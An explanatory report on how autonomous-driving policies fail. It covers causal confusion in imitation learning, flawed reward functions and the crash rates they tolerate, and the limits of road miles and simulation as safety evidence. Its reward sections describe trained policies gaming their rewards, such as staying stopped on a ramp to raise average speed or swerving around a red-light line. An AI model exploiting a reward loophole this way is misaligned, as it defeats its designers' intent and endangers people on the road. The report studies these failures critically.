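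Researchers recorded 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in one simulated town, trained networks on 2, 10, 50 or 100 of those hours, and tested them in that town and a new one. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car ran out of time after standing still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle. These failures became more common as the training data grew. In the new town, with new weather and no traffic, networks trained on 10 hours completed 91 per cent of their routes, while those trained on 100 hours completed 55 per cent. The share of runs that ended in a timeout rose from 4 to 42 per cent. The extra hours came from the same town and added little variety, so they mostly reinforced the false link between being stopped and staying stopped. Training the network to estimate its speed from the camera image reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

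Chance also affected which failure appeared. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. One tended to run into the back of other vehicles, and the other often stopped for no reason.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) described a related "copycat problem", in which a policy that receives its recent history repeats its last action. Developers now design systems to avoid relying on such cues. For example, Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their network's inputs because it predicts future motion so well that the network might have ignored the road.

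Larger models have not resolved the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a model can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its route. Driving models built on vision-language models score better, but the improvement could come from understanding causes or from new shortcuts in the language data, and standard driving scores don't show which. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), which deals with robots more generally, calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Researchers have found fixes for particular cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and at least one earlier paper blames distribution shift instead.

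### People who respond to the car

A recording shows how people behaved around the car that recorded them. They may behave differently around a car that drives itself, for example by cutting in because they expect it to give way. Waymo's scaling study used only miles driven by its human safety drivers. That gave the model good examples to copy, but it meant nobody in the data was reacting to a self-driving car.

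How well a recorded drive works depends on the traffic around it. In one of the simulators in Gao and colleagues' study, most scenarios add vehicles that were not in the original scene, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers towards the car being tested. A replay of the human's drive scored 0.88 out of 1 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. The human had driven well in the original traffic, but a replay can't react to the added vehicles.

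A learned policy can react, though not always well enough. *Lao Siji* (2026), another project that adapted openpilot, reports that closed-loop training greatly improved lane changes but left at-fault front collisions at 15 scenes per training run, many of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the researchers knew the human driver's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds, which can be enough to meet an oncoming car instead of a gap in traffic. Among similar versions, the one trained longer on recordings matched human paths most closely but also added the most at-fault failures.

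Drivers inside the car also adapt. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) describes experiments in which drivers began to speed when the steering wheel helped them stay in their lane. This cancelled out the safety benefit the system had at a fixed speed. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit.

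Melman and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which a driver who feels supported takes more risks, and the system responds with more support until it gradually replaces the driver. This becomes dangerous when the car leaves its operational design domain. They argue that nobody can fully predict such behaviour by studying the car or the driver alone. The concern applies more to systems that rely on an attentive driver, like Tesla's, than to robotaxis.

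Developers also have to decide what the car should assume about other people. If it assumes that they might do anything physically possible, it will drive too cautiously to be useful, but if it assumes that they will hold their speed, it will be unprepared for a sudden swerve. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) seeks a middle ground by using highway recordings to model how people move when they try to avoid a collision, which it calls other drivers' "reasonable foreseeable behaviors". A judgement about foreseeability can therefore become part of the car's software, and the quality of that judgement is limited by the quality of the recordings.

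Data from a deployed system can fill some of the gap. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used moments when human drivers took over from a driving model, and raised the model's success rate in closed-loop tests from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent. Training the model only to copy what the drivers did after taking over raised it to 75.30 per cent. Training on a fixed collision-avoidance objective helped most with oncoming vehicles, whose movements are fairly predictable, and helped less in other encounters. But developers can collect such data only after they have put the system on the road.

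### How specifically could a developer foresee these failures?

Researchers have understood the general mechanism of compounding error since 2010, so this kind of failure is foreseeable. A developer can also estimate how often it will happen by letting the policy drive in a simulator, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulator resembles the road. The exact situations in which the car will fail are much harder to predict. Gao and colleagues started each turn in one simulator from eight slightly different positions or speeds, and most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 per cent of the turns. A developer could therefore know roughly how often its car will run off the road at junctions without knowing at which ones.

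Developers who know about causal confusion in general may still not know which cue a particular policy relies on. An engineer who suspects that a policy relies on speed or past motion can remove that input and test the policy again. A cue that nobody suspects, such as the crosswalk paint in the earlier example, may go unnoticed until the car drives on a street without it. Developers have had published evidence since 2019 that testing a policy on held-back recordings doesn't reveal how often it will fail. A developer that tested only on recordings would therefore struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

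Developers can easily foresee that some failures will arise from how people interact with the car, since people have over-relied on automation for decades and drivers misjudge one another every day. Developers can also name some of the likely situations, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. How often these failures will happen is harder to predict, because it depends on how people will treat a car they have not yet encountered. Trials with safety drivers and small early releases can provide a first estimate, but people's behaviour may change again as they get used to the car.

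## What can go wrong when a driving system is trained on a reward?

A policy trained by imitation gets little practice at handling near-collisions or recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice in simulation. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes hybrid methods that train a policy by imitation first and then refine it with reinforcement learning. How the car drives after that depends on what the reward function counts and how much weight it gives each factor.

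### Putting everything into one number

A car that lost points for collisions and earned none for anything else would stay parked. If the designer adds points for progress, the car will move, but it may run a red light when the junction is empty and brake hard enough to hurt its passengers. The reward therefore also needs terms for legality and comfort. *PerlAD* (2026) trained the same system with different sets of reward terms. The system drove poorly with a distance term alone and best when that term was combined with terms for collisions, lane keeping and progress.

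The reward gives a policy no incentive to account for anything the formula omits, such as the air in the garage in Calo's example. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many other things a driving reward might need to cover, including wear on the vehicle, pollution and the experience of cyclists and nearby residents.

Even an obvious term in a reward can be hard to write. Suppose the car earns points in proportion to how much of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer to use the second.

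Published scoring schemes also define good driving differently. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark does not penalise running red lights, so a car can gain points by running one, because it makes progress and avoids braking hard.

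### The crash rate hidden in a penalty

The simple reward function from the start of this report gives one point per metre, subtracts ten for harsh braking and subtracts 100,000 for a collision. A parked car earns nothing, so, leaving braking aside, driving scores better than staying parked whenever the car averages more than 100 kilometres per collision. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. For driving to score better only when the car beats that average, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 829 million points.

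The penalty also sets a price on small risks. Suppose the car could remove a chance q of a collision by braking harshly. Braking costs 10 points, and not braking costs 100,000 × q points on average, so the higher-scoring choice is not to brake if q is below 1 in 10,000. A car that took a risk of almost that size ten times a day would crash about once every 1,000 days. In general:

largest added risk worth taking = points gained ÷ crash penalty

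A larger crash penalty reduces the risk of a crash, but no finite penalty eliminates it. An infinite penalty would keep the car parked, since every trip carries some risk. Anyone who writes a driving reward with a finite crash penalty has therefore accepted some rate of crashes, even if they haven't calculated it. The trained car may crash more often than that because it drives badly, or less often because taking risks would earn it little extra reward.

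Simulated drivers crashed more often when the penalty for crashing was low. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), each driver had its own crash penalty, chosen at random between 0 and 1 and scaled up with speed. Pairs in which both drivers had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. Raising the penalty for leaving the road made no further difference above about 0.25, probably because drivers had little to gain by hitting the edge of the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) treats the link between penalties and crashes as a useful feature, since researchers can tune simulated drivers to crash at a chosen rate and use them to test other software.

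### Checking published rewards

Knox and colleagues, mainly at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, and one that fails any of the last four may be.

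| Check | What the designer looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers gave such points |
| Preference order | A worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Accepted risk | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
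| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the trained policy has learned because it pays | A racing car that stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing terms | Outcomes that the formula leaves out | No count |
| Redundant terms | One outcome that the formula counts twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights that the designer adjusted until the car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
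| Incomplete description | Details missing from the published paper | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping a reward can discourage safe driving even when the change looks harmless. One reward took away points for changing lanes, which usually makes driving smoother but also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. In an early reward published with CARLA, the car earned one point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for the worst possible crash damage. By their calculation, a one-kilometre trip scored 1,003 points if the car arrived, 501 if it crashed halfway and 0 if it stayed parked. Training on this reward would still discourage crashing, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the remaining points. But sending out a car that was certain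 to crash would score higher than leaving it parked.

Two rewards passed that check, so Knox and colleagues worked out how many crashes each would tolerate. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which the score is the same for driving and staying parked:

score if parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

Isele and colleagues published one of these rewards in 2018, for a car turning at a junction. It gave 1 point for getting across, subtracted 10 for a collision and subtracted 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn took about four seconds and scored 0.8. A crash halfway scored −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scored −1. Turning and waiting have the same average score when the probability of a successful turn is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.83, which means roughly five successful turns for each crash. With turns about 20 metres long,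 a car could crash every 0.11 kilometres and still score as well as one that never turned.

The other reward, from a system for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, would allow a crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37. LeTS-Drive's reward allowed the fewest crashes of the nine, but it would still allow a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

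These were research projects in simulation. The calculations assume speeds and route lengths, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. Designers also have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a system penalized too heavily early in training may learn to stand still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, which imitation can provide, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

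They also suggest expressing the whole reward in money, so that designers can use figures other people have already debated. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020.

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error catch the worst loopholes, because they see the car misbehave and change the reward's weights. But this fits the reward to the particular training runs they watched. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final policy for longer than any of those runs. Longer training can produce a more capable policy, which may find a loophole that a weaker one missed.

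### The car that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policies of different sizes on them. In one task, cars on a ramp merge onto a highway. Software that imitates human drivers controls most of the cars, and the policy controls the acceleration of the self-driving ones. The policy receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

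The researchers wanted short average commutes without much acceleration. In the reward they gave the policy, they used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy, or stand-in, for commute time. This proxy looks reasonable, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the self-driving car stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway no longer had to make room for it, and because there were many more of them, the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

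As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward is the average speed of 20 cars, with 19 on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all 20 cars to 23 metres per second, the average is 23. If the car on the ramp stays still and the others continue at 25, the average is 23.75. The policy therefore earns a higher reward by leaving one passenger stuck on the ramp.

With four of the nine rewards, the behaviour got worse suddenly. When the networks reached a certain size, the proxy score jumped and performance on the real objective fell sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Larger networks did worse on the real objective with five of the nine rewards. The other four flaws did not have this effect, including a penalty for acceleration that was too small in the same merging task. In the traffic simulation, policies with finer control over acceleration also did worse on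 the real objective, while earning about the same proxy score.

A developer who had tested only the small networks would have seen cars that merged properly and scores that improved with size, and would naturally have predicted that a larger network would merge even better. Good results from a weaker version are therefore poor evidence about a stronger one trained on the same reward. The developer would need to repeat the tests after enlarging the network, training it for longer or giving it finer control.

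Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, they tested three detectors on pairs of policies, one bad and one good. The detectors gave the bad policy the higher warning score 53 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Detectors that did better on one task did worse on another.

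A developer could nevertheless have found the loophole before any training. Knox and colleagues' second check compares a trip with staying still, and simulating each choice once would have shown that the average-speed reward gives more points for staying on the ramp. It would have been much harder to predict how large a network had to be before it found the loophole. The check works well here because standing still is an obvious alternative to try, but a developer would have to think of a stranger manoeuvre before scoring it.

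### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, one policy controls many road users in a simulation and learns from all their experience. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who worked at Apple, used it to train a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without recordings of human driving. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world. The reward gave points for reaching destinations and penalised collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable acceleration. The weights on these terms varied between drivers, so some were cautious, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic.

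The trained policy beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks that it had never trained on. In 44,097 recorded Waymo scenarios from one benchmark, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it caused and could have avoided only five. In a separate simulation, all the drivers were copies of the policy set to put safety first, and they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure is not comparable with the human crash rate, because the policy met no real people and received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images.

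Abrupt changes appeared here too, but they were improvements. In a test where several lanes narrowed to one, a policy with a billion steps of experience got through only from the right-hand side. The policy began to merge across several lanes at around five billion steps and did so reliably by 100 billion. People who judge the final policy by early versions can therefore underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

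Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also anticipated that the policy might score more by running a long red light than by waiting, and they designed the simulation to prevent this. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so points count for less the longer the policy waits for them. Suppose each second of delay reduces their value by 1 per cent. A ten-second red light then reduces the value of the car's future points by about 10 per cent, and a 60-second light reduces it by about 45 per cent, a loss that may be larger than the penalty for running the light. The researchers limited red lights in training to ten seconds so that drivers with a high red-light penalty never gained by running them. The policy still waited at much longer lights in later tests.

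### Failures that a reward removes

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared rewards with imitation more directly in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their reward gave one point for reaching the destination and took one away for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second policy through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from what the first network would do in the situations that the second policy itself got into.

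In tests among replayed human traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7 per cent of scenarios. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving did so in 1.6 per cent, even though its training included a closed-loop stage, and self-play with no human data did so in 2.1 per cent. Training on the reward therefore led to less than half as many collisions as imitation, but only when combined with some human driving data. However, the combined policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenarios, against 0.6 per cent for pure self-play. The replayed drivers could not react to the car, so these figures are not estimates of crash rates on real roads.

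Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the weakness of pure self-play to what the reward leaves unspecified. A car can reach its destination safely in reverse or on the wrong side of the road unless the reward rules this out. Copies of one policy can also settle on a convention that works among themselves but that human drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern and uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play policies.

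Researchers are now extending these methods to cars that drive from camera images. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulation, then trains a camera-only network to copy that policy rather than to copy human drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned through self-play carries over to real-world sensor data after a small adjustment to the perception software.

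### Driving around the red light

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system, which they aimed to eventually run in a real car in their city. Their simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, pass around the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

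The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 per cent to this trick. In the rest, the cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, which their training allowed, but CARLA also penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction by then.

Other problems came from terms missing from the reward. It had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the city's map did not separate them from the much more common yield signs. In 14 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians beyond the collision penalty. When a pedestrian was already on a crosswalk, the car drove across in front of them in 15 per cent of tests. It usually passed behind them, which avoids a collision but is not how a driver is supposed to behave.

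As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Cusumano-Towner's team had modelled and penalised red lights in almost the same way as they had, yet that team's policy ran very few. That team's network was also about ten times larger, so greater capability does not always lead to more exploitation. Anyone who looked closely at the stop line could have seen that a car might drive around it, but it was much harder to predict whether a particular policy would learn to do so.

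A policy can also exploit a benchmark that its developers use as a reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at the points the car would reach after three and five seconds. A policy trained on that score could plan an erratic path between those points without lowering its score. It could also aim for whichever rated path was easiest to match. To prevent both problems, the researchers changed the reward before training so that it checked the path at every second from one to five and averaged over the rated paths.

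### Finding reward failures before release

Omitting an important outcome from the reward and penalizing crashes too lightly are both foreseeable mistakes, and a developer can check for them before training starts. It can list the outcomes that matter to people inside and outside the car, confirm that the reward formula covers each one, and calculate the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. Knox and colleagues published this method in 2021, and the calculation takes an afternoon. A developer that skipped it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have known its crash penalty was too low. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers document such choices so that outsiders can examine them.

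Developers can also expect a reward to have loopholes, but particular ones are harder to find. Scoring the trained policy with a measure not used in training helps. In the Tartu study, the reward did not penalize a car for going around the stop line, and the researchers found the trick only because CARLA counts violations differently. Runs that earn a high reward but fail a separate test of traffic law are therefore the ones to watch on video. Developers need to repeat this search whenever they make the policy more capable. They also need to include traffic that behaves like people, since copies of the policy may share its odd conventions.

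Some loopholes will remain after this search, which is a reason to put limits outside the learned policy. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its policy through self-play. Like Waymo, it has a separate layer check each proposed path, but PlusAI's layer checks for collisions and other basic constraints. Such a layer stops only manoeuvres that break one of its rules, so a collision check alone would let a car drive around a red light through an empty oncoming lane.

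## How much can testing and road miles reveal in advance?

Before releasing a driving policy, a developer wants to forecast how often the car will hurt someone and what the next harmful failure will look like. Road miles are good evidence about the rate of harm if there are enough of them, but weaker evidence about the next failure, which may be of a type nobody has recorded.

### How many miles without a crash are enough?

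Suppose a fleet drives n miles without killing anyone. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If the rate is r deaths per mile and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

An analyst can rule out any rate that would have made the clean record very unlikely, say less than 5 per cent. Since e⁻ʳⁿ falls to 0.05 when rn is about 3, the highest rate that remains plausible is:

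r ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer whose cars have driven 3 million miles without an injury can say with 95 per cent confidence that they injure someone less than once per million miles. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

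Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit, because precision depends on the number of events recorded. An estimate within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety". Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

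### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. That is about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. A count this small could be partly luck, but even if the long-run average for that distance is nearer nine, the reduction is still about 85 per cent.

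Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It has instead simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But because people had caused all of these crashes, the study could not uncover a fatal mistake that only a self-driving car would make.

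The crash comparison is also limited to surface streets in five metropolitan areas that get no appreciable snow, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways or in northern winters. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Even on a city street, the comparison would leave out a crash like that unless one of the vehicles also touched the Waymo.

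An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found a benefit. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and estimated that Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90 per cent. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so both may be right, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted.

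Outsiders can't make this comparison for other companies because, as IIHS points out, those companies release few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires companies to publish them.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools the data because smaller samples give less certain results, and it notes that safety researchers often pool data on emergency-braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far. Anyone who uses the result to forecast the next version's safety must also assume that it will be about as safe as the earlier ones.

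A bad update could go unnoticed in the pooled crash rate for some time. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week by June. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about five in the first week instead of the usual three. Even without the update, about one week in seven would have five or more by chance. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles after that first week.

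Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need roughly 14 million miles without such a crash to show from its own record that it does better. The whole fleet drives that far in less than a month, but it would need well over a year to show the same for deaths, based on the national rate. Pedestrians and passengers bear the risk in the meantime. Waymo therefore decides whether to release a version on other grounds, including a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

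These calculations also assume that crashes are independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same policy. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. Koopman asks what happens when all the traffic lights in a city go out. If 98 per cent of a thousand cars cope, 20 are in trouble at the same time. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles are poor evidence of how a fleet would handle such an outage.

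### The heavy tail

Testing can improve one car much more than another with the same failure rate. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or 1,000 times in a billion miles of testing. If there are only 100 types of surprise, all equally common, each type turns up about ten times and engineers have a good chance of fixing them all. If there are 100,000 types, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different, and testing has uncovered only 1 per cent of the types. Even if engineers fix all of those perfectly, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

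A distribution of hazards has a heavy tail when the rare types are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total risk, even though each one is very unlikely. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could prevent a developer from reaching acceptable safety by driving its cars and fixing failures as they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that a developer might have good evidence that it has dealt with every known hazard and still be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown ones.

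A rare situation can consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may contain few examples of this combination. There are also many possible combinations, since a thousand kinds of object make about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three.

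It is uncertain how heavy the tail of rare situations is, and Koopman left the question open in his 2018 slides. Waymo argues that its cars now drive so much that they regularly meet pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, and that its crash rate would be much higher if the cars could not cope. This is a reasonable argument against the most pessimistic view, because a driving policy can sometimes handle a situation it hasn't seen before, and many surprises end without harm. But a low crash rate doesn't show whether the remaining crashes come from a few causes that a developer could fix or from thousands that will each occur once.

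Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem by collecting more data. Retraining may fail to correct a car's behaviour even in a situation they know about, and he cites the trouble Waymo's cars had with school buses. Robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants, who advise a car when its software has low confidence about what to do. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not trained on.

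### Estimating what is missing from the log

A developer can use its own records to estimate how much of the tail it has yet to see. It sorts its logged failures into types and counts the types that appear exactly once. Then:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ failures logged

If 60 of 400 logged failures are of types seen only once, the next failure has about a 15 per cent chance of being of a new type. This is because a failure picked at random from the log has a 60 in 400 chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 399. A real next failure should behave in roughly the same way, although with a log of this size chance alone can shift the estimate by several percentage points.

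This is the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It estimates what statisticians call the "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from the sample. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that using observed frequencies instead fails because it gives all the probability to types already in the log and none to the rest.

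The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cases, which a failure rate can't do. With 100 types and 1,000 surprises, almost no type appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of types that appear only once, so the estimate is 99 per cent. The estimate also shows the limit of what repairs can achieve. In the example with 400 failures, a developer that fixed every known type perfectly, without causing new problems, would still have about 15 per cent of its failures. If the 400 had happened over 40 million miles, the car would go from one failure every 100,000 miles to about one every 670,000.

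Predicting failures from a driving log assumes that they will come from the same mix of roads, weather, traffic and software as the log. That assumption fails when the cars enter a new city or run a new version of the driving policy. A power cut that stops 50 cars at once also distorts the prediction, because the log records one event as 50 failures. The log also omits failures that nobody noticed.

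The estimate also depends on what counts as a type, which is the level-of-description problem again. If the developer uses broad types such as "hit a pedestrian", it will soon have seen them all, and the estimate will be near zero. If it also divides failures by the time of day, the colour of the van and the angle of the sun, every failure will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. One sensible choice is to group failures that a single repair would fix, and to define the groups before counting.

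One example of a type of situation may not be enough to train or test a system for it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to types that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in a system's data. Neither version identifies the missing types or how much harm they would do, so the 15 per cent could involve anything from scraped bumpers to deaths.

### Looking for failures in simulation

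The simplest way to look for failures in a simulator is to generate ordinary traffic and wait for crashes, but if the car drives well, nearly all the computing time is spent on uneventful drives. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting the results for the change.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on 1 drive in 100,000. The developer sets the simulator so that this happens on 1 drive in 10, which is 10,000 times too often, and gives each resulting crash a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 simulated drives there are about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated risk from cut-ins is:

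50 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 crash in 2 million drives

With ordinary traffic, the developer would need about 100 million simulated drives to see the same 50 crashes. Real gains are usually smaller, because nobody knows beforehand which situations to make more common. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes an adaptive method that works this out as it runs. The method estimated crash risk 2 to 20 times faster than simulation of ordinary traffic.

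The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often cut-ins happen on real roads. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000 drives, the risk is ten times higher than estimated. The estimate also leaves out any situation that the simulator can't produce.

A developer that mainly wants to find failures can drop the weights and use software to search for situations that make the car crash. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) argued in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a simulator is of limited use without a way to choose which scenarios to run. Kodiak, a self-driving truck developer, has built a search tool called BreakPoint for this purpose. It pairs the tool with a risk calculation that counts missing evidence against the truck, to give its engineers a reason to explore untested situations.

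A search can find a combination of conditions that no engineer had in mind, such as an unusual speed, an awkward gap and a wet road. The number of failures it finds is not a crash rate, because the search is designed to find failures. It also explores only the variables that engineers gave it, so Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" still holds for the variables, though not for every combination of them.

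*Fail2Drive* (2026) offers a more controlled way to look for weaknesses. It pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic but differs in one feature of the scene. If the car passes the familiar version and fails the other, the changed feature probably caused the failure. A test like this could expose a policy that relies on crosswalk paint, but only if the testers thought to remove the paint. The researchers do not argue that their results transfer directly to real roads.

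### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A simulator may produce failures that would not happen on the road, which wastes engineers' time, or miss failures that would, which gives them false confidence. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both kinds of error with a small-scale car on indoor tracks.

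The researchers tested an end-to-end network that had learned from camera recordings and a modular system that found obstacles with a lidar-type sensor. Each drove matching courses in a full simulation and in reality. The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, and software added virtual objects to their data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

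| System and course | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
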